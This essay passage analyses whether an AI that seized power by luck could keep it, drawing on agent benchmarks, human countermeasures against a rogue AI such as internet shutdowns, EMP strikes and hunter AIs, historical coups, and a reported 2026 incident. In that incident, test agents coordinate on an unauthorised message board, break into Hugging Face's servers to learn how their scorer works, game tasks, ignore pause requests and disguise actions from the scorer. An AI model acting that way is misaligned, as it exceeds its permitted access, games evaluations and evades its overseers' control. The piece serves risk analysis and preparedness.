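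The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AIs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AIs, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Extending an AI's time horizon from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much bigger improvement than extending it from three minutes to 30.

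METR stresses that a 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task an AI can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row would not count as a thousand-hour task, since many people could share them out. Ruling a country would involve both thousands of small jobs that copies of the AI could divide between them and a few long campaigns in which each move depends on the last.

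Nobody has measured the success rates that matter most for holding power. An AI that faces 48 potentially fatal tests in a year has a 62% chance of passing them all if it passes each 99% of the time, and a 95% chance if it passes each 99.9% of the time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the existing data about equally well, yet the 99% horizons they imply differ by a factor of 20.

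METR's tasks are mostly tidy software problems that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Deciding which general to trust is probably closer to that sort of task than to fixing a program.

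AI agents also do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those needing four to eight hours, up from 13%. Under Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard, a 46% success rate would fall to 21% on tasks twice as long. Success on OpenAI's tasks fell more slowly than that, although a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

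### Running a business for a year

Another set of tests comes closer to the everyday work of holding power, because the agent has to keep something running. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. Every subtask is very simple, yet performance often deteriorated over a long run, so the difficulty came from having to keep going rather than from any single task.

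Newer versions are longer and more competitive. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena several agents compete, each with one machine. Other simulations from 2026 have agents run a supermarket or a group of online stores. Most of these simulations score an agent mainly by its final balance, which is a poor guide to its chances of staying in power. An agent that makes steady small profits can finish with the same balance as one that nearly goes bankrupt twice, but the second would be a much less secure ruler.

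*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of AI models into bias, the same mistake every time, and variance, mistakes that differ from one run to the next. It calls the share due to variance "error-incoherence". In all the tasks and leading models measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less in others, so scale alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. An AI that had seized power might therefore lose it through a pointless blunder, even if no opponent outwitted it.

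### From failed tasks to lost power

However, an AI can fail a task without losing the country. The AI with four challenges a month fails about six times in an average year but still has a 55% chance of lasting that year, because only one failure in ten is fatal. If one in a hundred were fatal, its chance of lasting five years would rise from 5% to 74%. The share of failures that are fatal could therefore matter more than how often the AI fails. An AI that depends on a single data centre could survive very few failures, while one with backups in forty countries could recover from most of them.

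An AI can't always recover from its mistakes. Agents in METR's tests can already correct themselves before they finish, so when they fail a task, it is because they didn't fix their mistakes in time. Failures that aren't fatal can also make later ones more dangerous. *AutoVend* points out that a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long afterwards. Similarly, an AI that wasted its reserves on a minor revolt would have less left for a serious one.

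Copies of the AI could also check each other's work. If three copies vote on each decision, and each is independently right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. Over 20 decisions, this raises the chance of getting every one right from 12% to 57%. But if the copies have the same blind spots and always get the same decisions wrong, the chance stays at 12%.

If failures on long tasks are mostly incoherent, as Hägele and colleagues found, copies of an AI could correct many of them by voting. But Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of sets. Copies of one model seem to agree too often for voting to remove most of their mistakes, although it might work better if the copies used different methods or had different information.

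A stronger reply is that AI is improving rapidly. The 50% horizon grew roughly twelvefold in the year or so between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Ord reads Hamilton's results as showing that newer models have a lower hazard throughout a task, with little change in how it falls as the task goes on. If the hazard of losing power also fell twelvefold, a constant hazard of 0.05 a month would drop to about 0.004, and the share of winners still in power after five years would rise from 5% to 78%. Fewer than 1% would last a century, but five years could be long enough to do a great deal of permanent harm. An AI able to seize power at all, even by luck, would probably be much more capable than the models of 2025, so we can infer little from their failure rates about how long it would keep power.

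None of these tests, though, includes people trying to bring the agent down. METR's tasks do not get harder because an agent has passed one, and the rivals in the vending arena compete only to sell more drinks. An AI in power would face opponents who learn from each failed attempt, so its risk of losing power at any given time would depend heavily on what those opponents could still do.

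## What people could still do after losing control

After a takeover, people can no longer remove the AI by ordinary means, but they may still have extraordinary ones. A *countermeasure* is anything people do after the decisive act to weaken, isolate or remove the AI. The third premise of the argument for collapse is that enough people could still use countermeasures when the AI makes a mistake.

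*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". If it is impossible, people cannot regain control however many mistakes the AI makes. If it is only extremely costly, the outcome depends on what people can do, what they would lose by doing it, and whether they can agree to do it.

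### Cutting power and networks

The simplest countermeasure is to cut the electricity to the AI's data centre. This would work only if people knew where the AI was running and could reach the power lines, and if the AI had no working copies elsewhere. It would do little harm to other people if the AI ran at one site with its own supply, but much more if the same lines fed a city. An AI that seized power by luck might be vulnerable to this because it had no time to make backups, or made them all on one grid.

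If copies have spread across many countries, people could try to stop them from communicating. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks whether the United States could shut down the global internet by itself at short notice. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considers three ways of doing it:

- The companies that run the internet's backbone could stop announcing the routes that data should take. Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but the US would need control of most of these companies at once, and many are abroad.
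- The operators of the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could turn them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the US. However, other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Work crews or soldiers could disconnect the buildings and undersea cables that carry the most traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are over 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private links, and Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection would be physically impossible in any useful time.

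An internet shutdown would disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of power and water plants. It would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

Some of Vermeer's doubts apply less to an AI that seized power by luck. He assumes the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and can function without human maintainers, and he often points out that a clever AI could get around an obstacle. Even a mediocre AI could probably store numerical addresses, but rebuilding fast connections through thousands of small networks while their owners try to block it would take much more skill.

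### Military force

Armed forces could attack data centres or the power stations that supply them. Advanced chips are vulnerable to such attacks because they sit in large buildings that cannot move. The attackers would need a list of targets, weapons that human commanders still control, and either consent from the countries where the targets are or a willingness to attack without it. Vermeer left such strikes out of his analysis because they would be hard to carry out worldwide, though he suggests that others study them.

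People could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to a field of more than three-quarters of the maximum strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Nobody could find out how well the method works without trying it.

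The pulses might do more harm to people than to the AI, because they could wreck the electricity grid and the computers that people would need to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable, and notes that if people know where the AI is running, cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better.

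### Using other AI systems

People could also use other AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two such tools. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than pulses or an internet shutdown, but highly speculative.

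A hunter might need as much independence as the AI it is hunting, and people could then lose control of it too. Restrictions that kept it safe might make it too weak to win. On the other hand, its owners could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could steal. But if the rogue AI had captured the largest data centres in its decisive act, the hunter would be the one short of computing power.

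How fast people can remove a rogue AI's copies matters more than how early they start. Suppose the AI has copies on 1,000 computers, and a hunter program can halve the number every five days, allowing for new infections. The program would need about 50 days to remove them all. If people wait 30 days before starting it and the copies double every five days in the meantime, there will be 64,000 copies, and removing them will take about 80 days. The 30-day delay therefore postpones the finish by about 60 days, from day 50 to day 110, but the program still succeeds if the AI does nothing irreversible before then. If the copies spread faster than the program can delete them, however, it will never finish, even if it starts on the first day.

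### Withdrawing labour and obedience

An AI without enough robots needs people to repair transformers, replace broken chips and deliver fuel, and those people could strike. They wouldn't need weapons, but enough of them would have to stop work at once and hold out for longer than the machines could run unattended. A strike by power workers would also cut off homes and hospitals, so people might give in before the AI's hardware failed. The AI could also threaten the strikers or bribe some to return. A strike would be useless against a self-sufficient AI, but an AI that seized power by luck might not have checked that it could do without its technicians.

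If an AI rules through soldiers, police and officials, they could refuse its orders, and the AI cannot watch or replace all of them at once. The first to refuse run the greatest risk, so each person has reason to wait for others, which is also a central problem in resisting coups. They also have to know that the orders come from the AI, because a soldier who would never obey a machine might obey a convincing imitation of his commander's voice.

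A few insiders could help strangers refuse orders together by warning the public, if the warning reached those strangers and they believed it. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which developers realise what their escaped model is doing, and several employees are alarmed enough to tell the public.

### Finding out who is attacking

Government officials might spend the first days of a takeover arguing about who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of four two-hour exercises that RAND ran in 2025, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. About a third of the 50 or so participants were current or former officials, and most of the rest were researchers.

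In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. If it was China, participants wanted to prepare for a confrontation, for instance over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so a wrong guess might have turned the most useful ally into an enemy.

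The second half took place a week later, when participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. They thought the government had little ability to shut down vulnerable machines selectively, and many of its plans would have depended on private companies and foreign manufacturers. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organise a response. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

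The exercises are better evidence of what officials would argue about than of whether a response would work, because the organisers didn't simulate how any countermeasure would affect the AI. The AI in the scenario also never communicated or explained its aims. A real AI that needed human workers would have to give them orders, which would reveal something about its aims and weaknesses.

Participants found some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum reply to another RAND paper, argues that infrastructure defences good enough to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also stop a rogue state or company using one. People could therefore strengthen these defences without first agreeing on which threat is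 most serious.

### Emergency plans

Governments could settle some of these questions in advance. In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear agreement on the best warning signs of a loss of control, and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. An AI may also behave differently in tests than in use, which makes early detection harder.

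China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the US government could improve its own preparations, drawing on fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts must prepare without knowing what form a threat will take. Loss of control is one of its three scenarios. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who would declare an international AI emergency, and who would speak to the public when false messages were everywhere. An AI that could imitate officials would benefit from any confusion about who had these roles.

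Some AI companies have their own emergency plans. Under changes OpenAI described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), staff have 30 minutes to show that one of the most severe alerts is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it. This rule should help prevent a takeover, but it would be of little use once an AI had taken away the company's ability to pause anything.

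### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI changed its procedures because in July 2026 its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident gives some idea of how quickly people can notice an attack by AI agents and trace its source.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, with fewer safeguards than it applies to the models it sells. The agents in these tests were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

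Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They had worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but believed the automatic scorer would also check their methods. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and not, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July, to steal answers.

OpenAI says the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Hugging Face, reported no evidence that the intruders had altered its public models or datasets. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

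Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI's security team received an alert about suspicious activity in the company's own systems on 19 July, the day agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. The team connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned they had already been revoked. The RAND exercise had allowed a week for attribution, and OpenAI needed longer even though the agents were its own.

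An OpenAI team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

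The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI began stopping the remaining test runs on 19 July and later quarantined the model mainly responsible.

Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to defend itself. When it asked commercial models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish them from an attacker's. The company then ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. People fighting an AI that had taken over might have the same problem, or the AI might control the commercial models.

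The agents made mistakes that an opponent could have exploited. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead when another posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Anyone who could post convincing messages on the board might have misdirected hundreds of agents, but the responders in early July didn't know how much the board mattered, so they couldn't exploit this weakness.

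This is weak evidence about a takeover, because people owned the machines throughout. OpenAI could stop the test runs and lock away the model, and Hugging Face could rebuild its servers. After a takeover, people would no longer have these ordinary means of correction. The agents were also working toward a better test score, not trying to hold on to the computers they had entered. They disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, but on a small scale and to fool the scorer. An AI that was determined to keep its hold on the computers might be far harder to remove.

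The slow detection is also an uncertain guide to what would happen after a takeover. If an AI had openly seized power, people would already know something was wrong and would be looking for the cause, but the AI might control the logs and alarms that OpenAI and Hugging Face relied on.

### Late and divided opponents

People may respond too weakly or too late. The most powerful countermeasures hurt the people who use them, so governments would be tempted to wait for better information or for another country to act first. Some people might profit from the AI's rule and defend it, and others might depend on its services too heavily to risk a shutdown.

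Countermeasures can also interfere with each other. Vermeer suggests using them in layers, starting with AI that hunts the rogue AI, then restricting the internet, and using electromagnetic pulses only as a last resort. In the opposite order, the pulses could destroy the computers that the hunting AI needs, and disconnecting the internet could keep that AI from reaching its targets. Governments acting without a common plan might easily get the order wrong.

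But an unskilled AI would have to notice and respond to many different moves by its opponents. If people make 50 independent attempts at sabotage and the AI has a 95% chance of noticing each one, there is a 92% chance that it misses at least one. Disagreement among its opponents could make them harder to predict, since some would strike, some would negotiate and some would quietly disconnect cables. The AI could also harm itself by overreacting, for example by arresting the engineers who maintained its electricity supply.

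The 92% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. If everyone plans over a telephone network that the AI can monitor, it may discover all 50 at once. The AI could also learn from failed attempts where its defences are weak.

One unnoticed act of sabotage may not be enough to regain control. If the AI has copies in many countries, its opponents would have to remove nearly all of them before the remaining copies could spread again, which would take a lot of agreement and planning. An AI that won by luck is therefore most vulnerable soon after it seizes power, before it has spread, but that is also when people are least likely to have worked out what happened.

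## What happened to historical seizures of power after they succeeded

People have seized power hundreds of times, so history offers some evidence on the second and third premises, that holding power means passing further tests and that surviving opponents can exploit the winner's mistakes. But the standard records of successful coups leave out the fastest collapses. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The leaders of the August 1991 Soviet coup deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, so their coup counts as a failure under this rule.

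Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the chief executive. They found 457 attempts and counted 227 as successful because the plotters held power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". The main alternative was to ask whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but that requires knowing what they wanted, and plotters nearly always claim to be promoting freedom. Powell and Thyne still use the seven-day rule. Their current data page tentatively lists an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they promise to add the outcome within a week.

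A winner who succeeded only by luck might well lose power in that first week. If the plotters in a tenth of the 230 failed attempts had first held power for a few days, there would have been 250 winners in total, and 23 of them, or about 9%, would have lost power within a week. Nobody seems to have counted how many actually did, and a study that starts from the list of successful coups would miss all of these short-lived winners.

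### How long leaders last

Archigos, a dataset of the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, includes people who ruled for less than a day. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) reports that the median leader stayed in office for 729 days and the average was 1,523 days. About 5% of leaders lasted less than three weeks, and about 5% lasted more than 16 years.

These figures don't fit a model in which all leaders have the same constant chance of losing office each day. Under that model, an average tenure of 1,523 days would imply a median of about 1,056 days, with 5% of leaders lasting 78 days or less and 5% lasting more than 12.5 years. Real leaders lose office very early, or last very long, more often than that. Either leaders become safer the longer they hold office, or some were safer from the start. These figures don't show which, and neither did the data on AI agents.

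Most leaders in the Archigos dataset took office under their country's rules and left under them too, for instance by losing an election. Leaders who came to power irregularly, such as through a coup, were over three times as likely to lose it irregularly. Only about 20% of leaders whom domestic opponents forced out irregularly avoided exile, prison and death over the following year, so a usurper has strong reasons to fight to stay in office.

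### Leaders who overthrew a whole regime

*The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell, 2018) studies 773 people who took over non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016, and sorts them by how they took power. It leaves out anyone who held power for less than a week, so its data have the same gap as the coup data.

| Type of entry | What it includes | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Inheritance, selection by a ruling party, the first leader after independence | 431 |
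| Irregular reorganisation | Coups that change the leader but keep the regime, emergency appointments during a crisis | 183 |
| Irregular replacement | Rebellions, mass protests and coups that overthrow the whole regime | 139 |
| Foreign installation | Another country's forces put the leader in office | 20 |

Sudduth and Bell estimate that leaders who had overthrown a whole regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who came in through an irregular reorganisation. They modelled each leader's chances, year by year, of staying in power or leaving it in one of five ways, and adjusted for the leader's age and time in office and for the country's wealth, economic growth, wars and type of dictatorship.

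This advantage applied to only some threats. Leaders who had overthrown a regime faced less danger from rebellions, mass protests and further regime-changing coups. They were no safer from assassins or foreign armies, and at first no safer from their own colleagues. The advantage against outside challengers also faded, and was no longer statistically significant after eight or nine years.

The Archigos data seem to show the opposite, since leaders in it who entered irregularly were more likely to leave irregularly. The two results probably differ because Archigos includes democracies, where leaders usually enter and leave by the rules, and because the Archigos comparison treats all irregular entries alike. Sudduth and Bell compare dictators with other dictators. They also found that leaders who came in through a coup that kept the regime were more likely than others to fall to a coup of the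 same kind, although the difference was not significant in the leaders' first two years in office.

About 60% of the leaders who took power through a coup, civil war or protest still held it three years later, much the same as for leaders who took office by regular means. If the risk of leaving office was constant, it was 1.4% a month, less than a third of the 5% in the earlier invented example. Some leaders left voluntarily, so the risk of being overthrown was lower still.

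This counts against any claim that people who seize power usually lose it quickly. It is weaker evidence about lucky winners, because the data don't include each leader's odds beforehand. A general with most of the army behind him and a captain who happened to find the palace gate open would both be listed as successful coup leaders.

### When rivals mistake luck for strength

Sudduth and Bell explain the advantage as a signal. Every dictator claims to have strong support, and even weak ones can hold parades and rig elections, so rivals learn little from these. Overthrowing a regime is much harder to fake, because it takes supporters who are willing to risk their lives and strong enough to win. Rivals who would have to defeat those supporters decide not to try. The signal doesn't deter assassins, who don't have to defeat the supporters, foreign superpowers, which easily can, or the leader's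 own colleagues, who are among them. The signal fades because rulers change their supporters over time. Omar al-Bashir took power in Sudan with the backing of Islamists but later jailed their best-known leader, Hassan al-Turabi.

Sudduth and Bell don't discuss lucky victories. But the signal in their explanation works through what rivals believe, so a weak winner can benefit from it too, as long as rivals don't know how much luck contributed to the victory.

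For example, rivals might at first think a new ruler is equally likely to be strong or weak. With the success rates in Denrell and colleagues' earlier example, his victory would raise the chance that he is strong to 91%. If a revolt would beat a strong ruler 10% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time, the rivals would give a revolt about a 15% chance of success. If they then learned that a freak accident had decided the contest, they would return to their original view of the ruler, and a revolt's chance of success would rise to 35%. Rivals who wanted at least a 25% chance would revolt only if they knew about the accident.

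An AI that won by luck might deter people in the same way, but people who had already foiled hundreds of other AIs would have good reason to suspect it had just been lucky. One obvious blunder could also expose the bluff. And the bluff would do little to stop someone who, like an assassin, could hurt the AI without confronting it, such as a technician who could quietly cut its power.

It's also unclear how much of the advantage that Sudduth and Bell found comes from reputation. Most leaders who overthrow a regime presumably have strong supporters, who would protect them even if rivals underestimated them, so the data can't show how long a leader who had the reputation without the supporters would last.

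### Coups as coordination problems

Luck can also produce real power, according to the theory of coups in Singh's *Seizing Power*, which is based on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others do. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, people on the ground can rarely tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Singh found that success was strongly correlated with the ability to project control.

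Suppose a country has ten garrisons, and each will obey the plotters only if it expects most of the others to. Either all ten or none could obey, depending on what they expect of each other. Plotters who control one garrison and a radio station might win over the other nine by convincing them that the coup has already succeeded. If the transmitter were broken, the same plotters would have only their own garrison. Whether it works is a matter of luck, but plotters who succeed this way still command a real army of ten garrisons.

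Power seized in a coup can disappear as quickly as it came, because each garrison obeys only while it expects the others to. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011) recounts that the plotters of Spain's 1981 coup attempt forgot to cut the king's telephone line, and he used it to tell loyal officers to stay out of the coup. An AI that ruled through human soldiers and officials might similarly have far more power than its skill would suggest, but lose it within days if they came to expect each other to disobey.

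### Outside powers

*Electoral Reversals* treats seizing power and keeping it as two steps, each with its own probability. Goemans and Marinov think that most causes raise or lower both probabilities together. A weak state, for instance, is easier both to seize and to hold. They know of no argument that any cause makes a coup easier but keeping power harder. They allow for causes that affect only the first step, such as an army's practice at carrying out coups.

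A lucky break during a coup usually helps the plotters win without changing their chances of staying in power. If two groups of plotters are equally able and face the same opponents, a group that had a 1% chance of winning is as likely to keep power as one that had a 50% chance. Long odds therefore support the argument for collapse only if the winner was less able or faced stronger opponents.

A new regime's strongest opponents may be abroad. Goemans and Marinov note that foreign governments are often too slow to stop a coup but have time to influence what happens afterwards. In their data on more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001, most plotters who succeeded before the end of the Cold War kept power for themselves. After 1990, 74% of successful coups led to competitive elections within five years. Countries that depended on Western aid were especially likely to hold elections after 1990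 but not before, which suggests that pressure from donors was part of the reason.

*Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) studied how reactions at home and abroad affected how long leaders lasted after coups. It argued that hostile reactions would shorten a leader's time in power, and found that international reactions had a large influence, especially those from strong actors. It also found tentative evidence that the reactions of individual states mattered most during the Cold War and those of international organisations afterwards.

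### Former allies and failed revolts

A new ruler also has to deal with the people who helped him win. They have just shown that they are able and willing to overthrow a government, but he may need them to fend off everyone else. In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) examined how dictators who took power in regime-changing coups handled this problem, using data on 289 members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000. The dictators were more likely to purge civilians than colleagues in the military or security forces, whom they needed for protection. Among their military and security colleagues, they were more likely to purge those who had helped lead the coup.

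Dictators may have a good opportunity to purge some elites just after taking power. Goldring and Matthews cite earlier work by Sudduth, who argued that elites are unlikely to overthrow a leader they have just helped to install, which lowers the risk of retaliation.

Purges can still remove the wrong people. After the Iraqi coup of July 1968, President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr dismissed Hardan al-Tikriti, one of his main fellow plotters, because Saddam Hussein had convinced him that al-Tikriti was planning another coup. Al-Bakr later sent another of the 1968 plotters, Salih Ammash, abroad as an ambassador. In 1979 Saddam forced al-Bakr out and took his place.

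A failed coup can make a ruler safer. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, used data on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 to show that dictators often gain much more personal power soon after a coup against them fails. The failed coup reveals who is disloyal, gives the ruler a reason to act, and makes further threats from his colleagues less credible. Failed assassinations and the start of civil wars, which come from outside the regime, did not have this effect.

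Muammar Gaddafi seized power in Libya in 1969 and ruled through a council of 12 officers. By 1974 he had given up his administrative duties and seemed to be losing influence. In 1975 some members of the council and several army officers attempted a coup. Gaddafi defeated it, cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977, and gave sensitive army posts to members of his tribe. He needed help from East German advisers to crush another revolt in 1980, and then built several overlapping armed forces to guard against the regular army.

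Gaddafi kept power for 42 years. Each test he passed made the next one easier, whereas the formula p^k assumes that the tests are independent. But what he learned mostly protected him against his own officers. He fell in 2011 to a popular uprising that became a civil war, with NATO aircraft supporting the rebels.

### Four quick collapses

On 15 March 44 BC, Roman senators killed the dictator Julius Caesar in a plot involving about 60 of them. They had made little preparation for governing afterwards. Brutus, one of their leaders, had persuaded the others to spare Mark Antony, who was consul and Caesar's ally. Antony obtained Caesar's papers and much of his money, and Caesar's funeral set off riots against the killers. Brutus and his fellow leader Cassius left Rome within about a month. They raised armies in the east, but Antony and Caesar's heir Octavian defeated them at Philippi in 42 BC.

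The clearest case of a lucky winner is False Dmitry I. He claimed to be Ivan the Terrible's son Dmitry, who had almost certainly died in 1591, and he invaded Russia from Poland in 1604 with a small army. Tsar Boris Godunov's forces beat him badly in January 1605, but Godunov died unexpectedly in April, much of his army changed sides, and Dmitry entered Moscow in June. Dmitry condemned the nobleman Vasily Shuisky to death for plotting against him but pardoned him and let him return to court. In May 1606, days after Dmitry had married a Polish Catholic and brought many Polish guests to Moscow, Shuisky's conspirators stormed the palace and killed him, and Shuisky became tsar.

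In Germany, the politician Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin on 13 March 1920 with a brigade of rebellious troops. Army commanders refused to fire on the rebels, so the government fled. It called a general strike, which millions of workers joined, and Berlin lost its trains, water and electricity. Many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. On 17 March he gave up, so the coup counts as a failure under the seven-day rule.

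Burkina Faso's 2015 coup lasted almost exactly as long as the seven-day threshold. The presidential guard arrested the interim president, Michel Kafando, on 16 September, and the next day General Gilbert Diendéré declared himself in charge. Crowds protested, as they had the year before when they drove out a long-serving president. The African Union suspended the country, West African leaders tried to negotiate, and regular army units marched on the capital. Kafando returned to office on 23 September.

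All four winners left strong opponents in place, which supports the third premise. Brutus clearly made a mistake in sparing Antony, as Dmitry did in pardoning Shuisky, and both opponents took advantage. Mistakes made after the coup mattered less for Kapp and Diendéré. They had captured the capital without winning over the people who would have to obey them, so it isn't obvious that a cleverer ruler could have saved either coup.

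### Pizarro and the Bolsheviks

Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured Atahualpa, the Inca ruler, at Cajamarca in November 1532. The empire had just been through a civil war, which doesn't count as luck here because it was part of Pizarro's starting position. But he was lucky that Atahualpa underestimated the Spaniards and came to meet them with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants.

Pizarro then had a lot of help. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him while he was a prisoner, so the Spaniards could use the empire's chain of command for months. More Spanish soldiers arrived in 1533. Atahualpa's enemies in the civil war and several peoples who resented Inca rule joined the Spaniards. The Spaniards also put a cooperative prince, Manco Inca, on the throne.

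Pizarro's opponents learned too. Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco for about ten months, while his generals trapped Spanish relief columns in mountain passes and destroyed them with boulders. Fewer than 200 Spaniards defended Cuzco, and they would probably have lost it without their far more numerous indigenous allies. Pizarro later quarrelled with his partner Diego de Almagro, and Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro in 1541, but Spain kept Peru until the 1820s.

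The Bolsheviks seized Petrograd, then Russia's capital, in October 1917 (Old Style). They may not have succeeded by luck, since much of the city's garrison supported them or stayed neutral, and they might well have won again if the attempt had been repeated. Their case is a better test of whether a group with little experience of government can hold a country where most people want someone else in charge, since they won only about a quarter of the vote in the election held soon afterwards.

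The Bolsheviks' first problems were much like Kapp's. Civil servants went on strike and the State Bank refused to release money. The Bolsheviks sent armed men to take the money and gradually replaced or intimidated the strikers. Unlike Kapp, they had an organised party, armed workers, and local councils of workers and soldiers through which they could govern. In January 1918 they closed the newly elected assembly after a single session.

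The Bolsheviks also changed course when a policy was failing. In March 1918 they gave up vast territory to make peace with Germany. They recruited tens of thousands of former tsarist officers and assigned political commissars to watch them. In 1921, after peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, they allowed private trade again. Their opponents in the civil war never united properly and mostly attacked at different times from different directions. The Bolsheviks were also lucky that Lenin survived being shot in August 1918.

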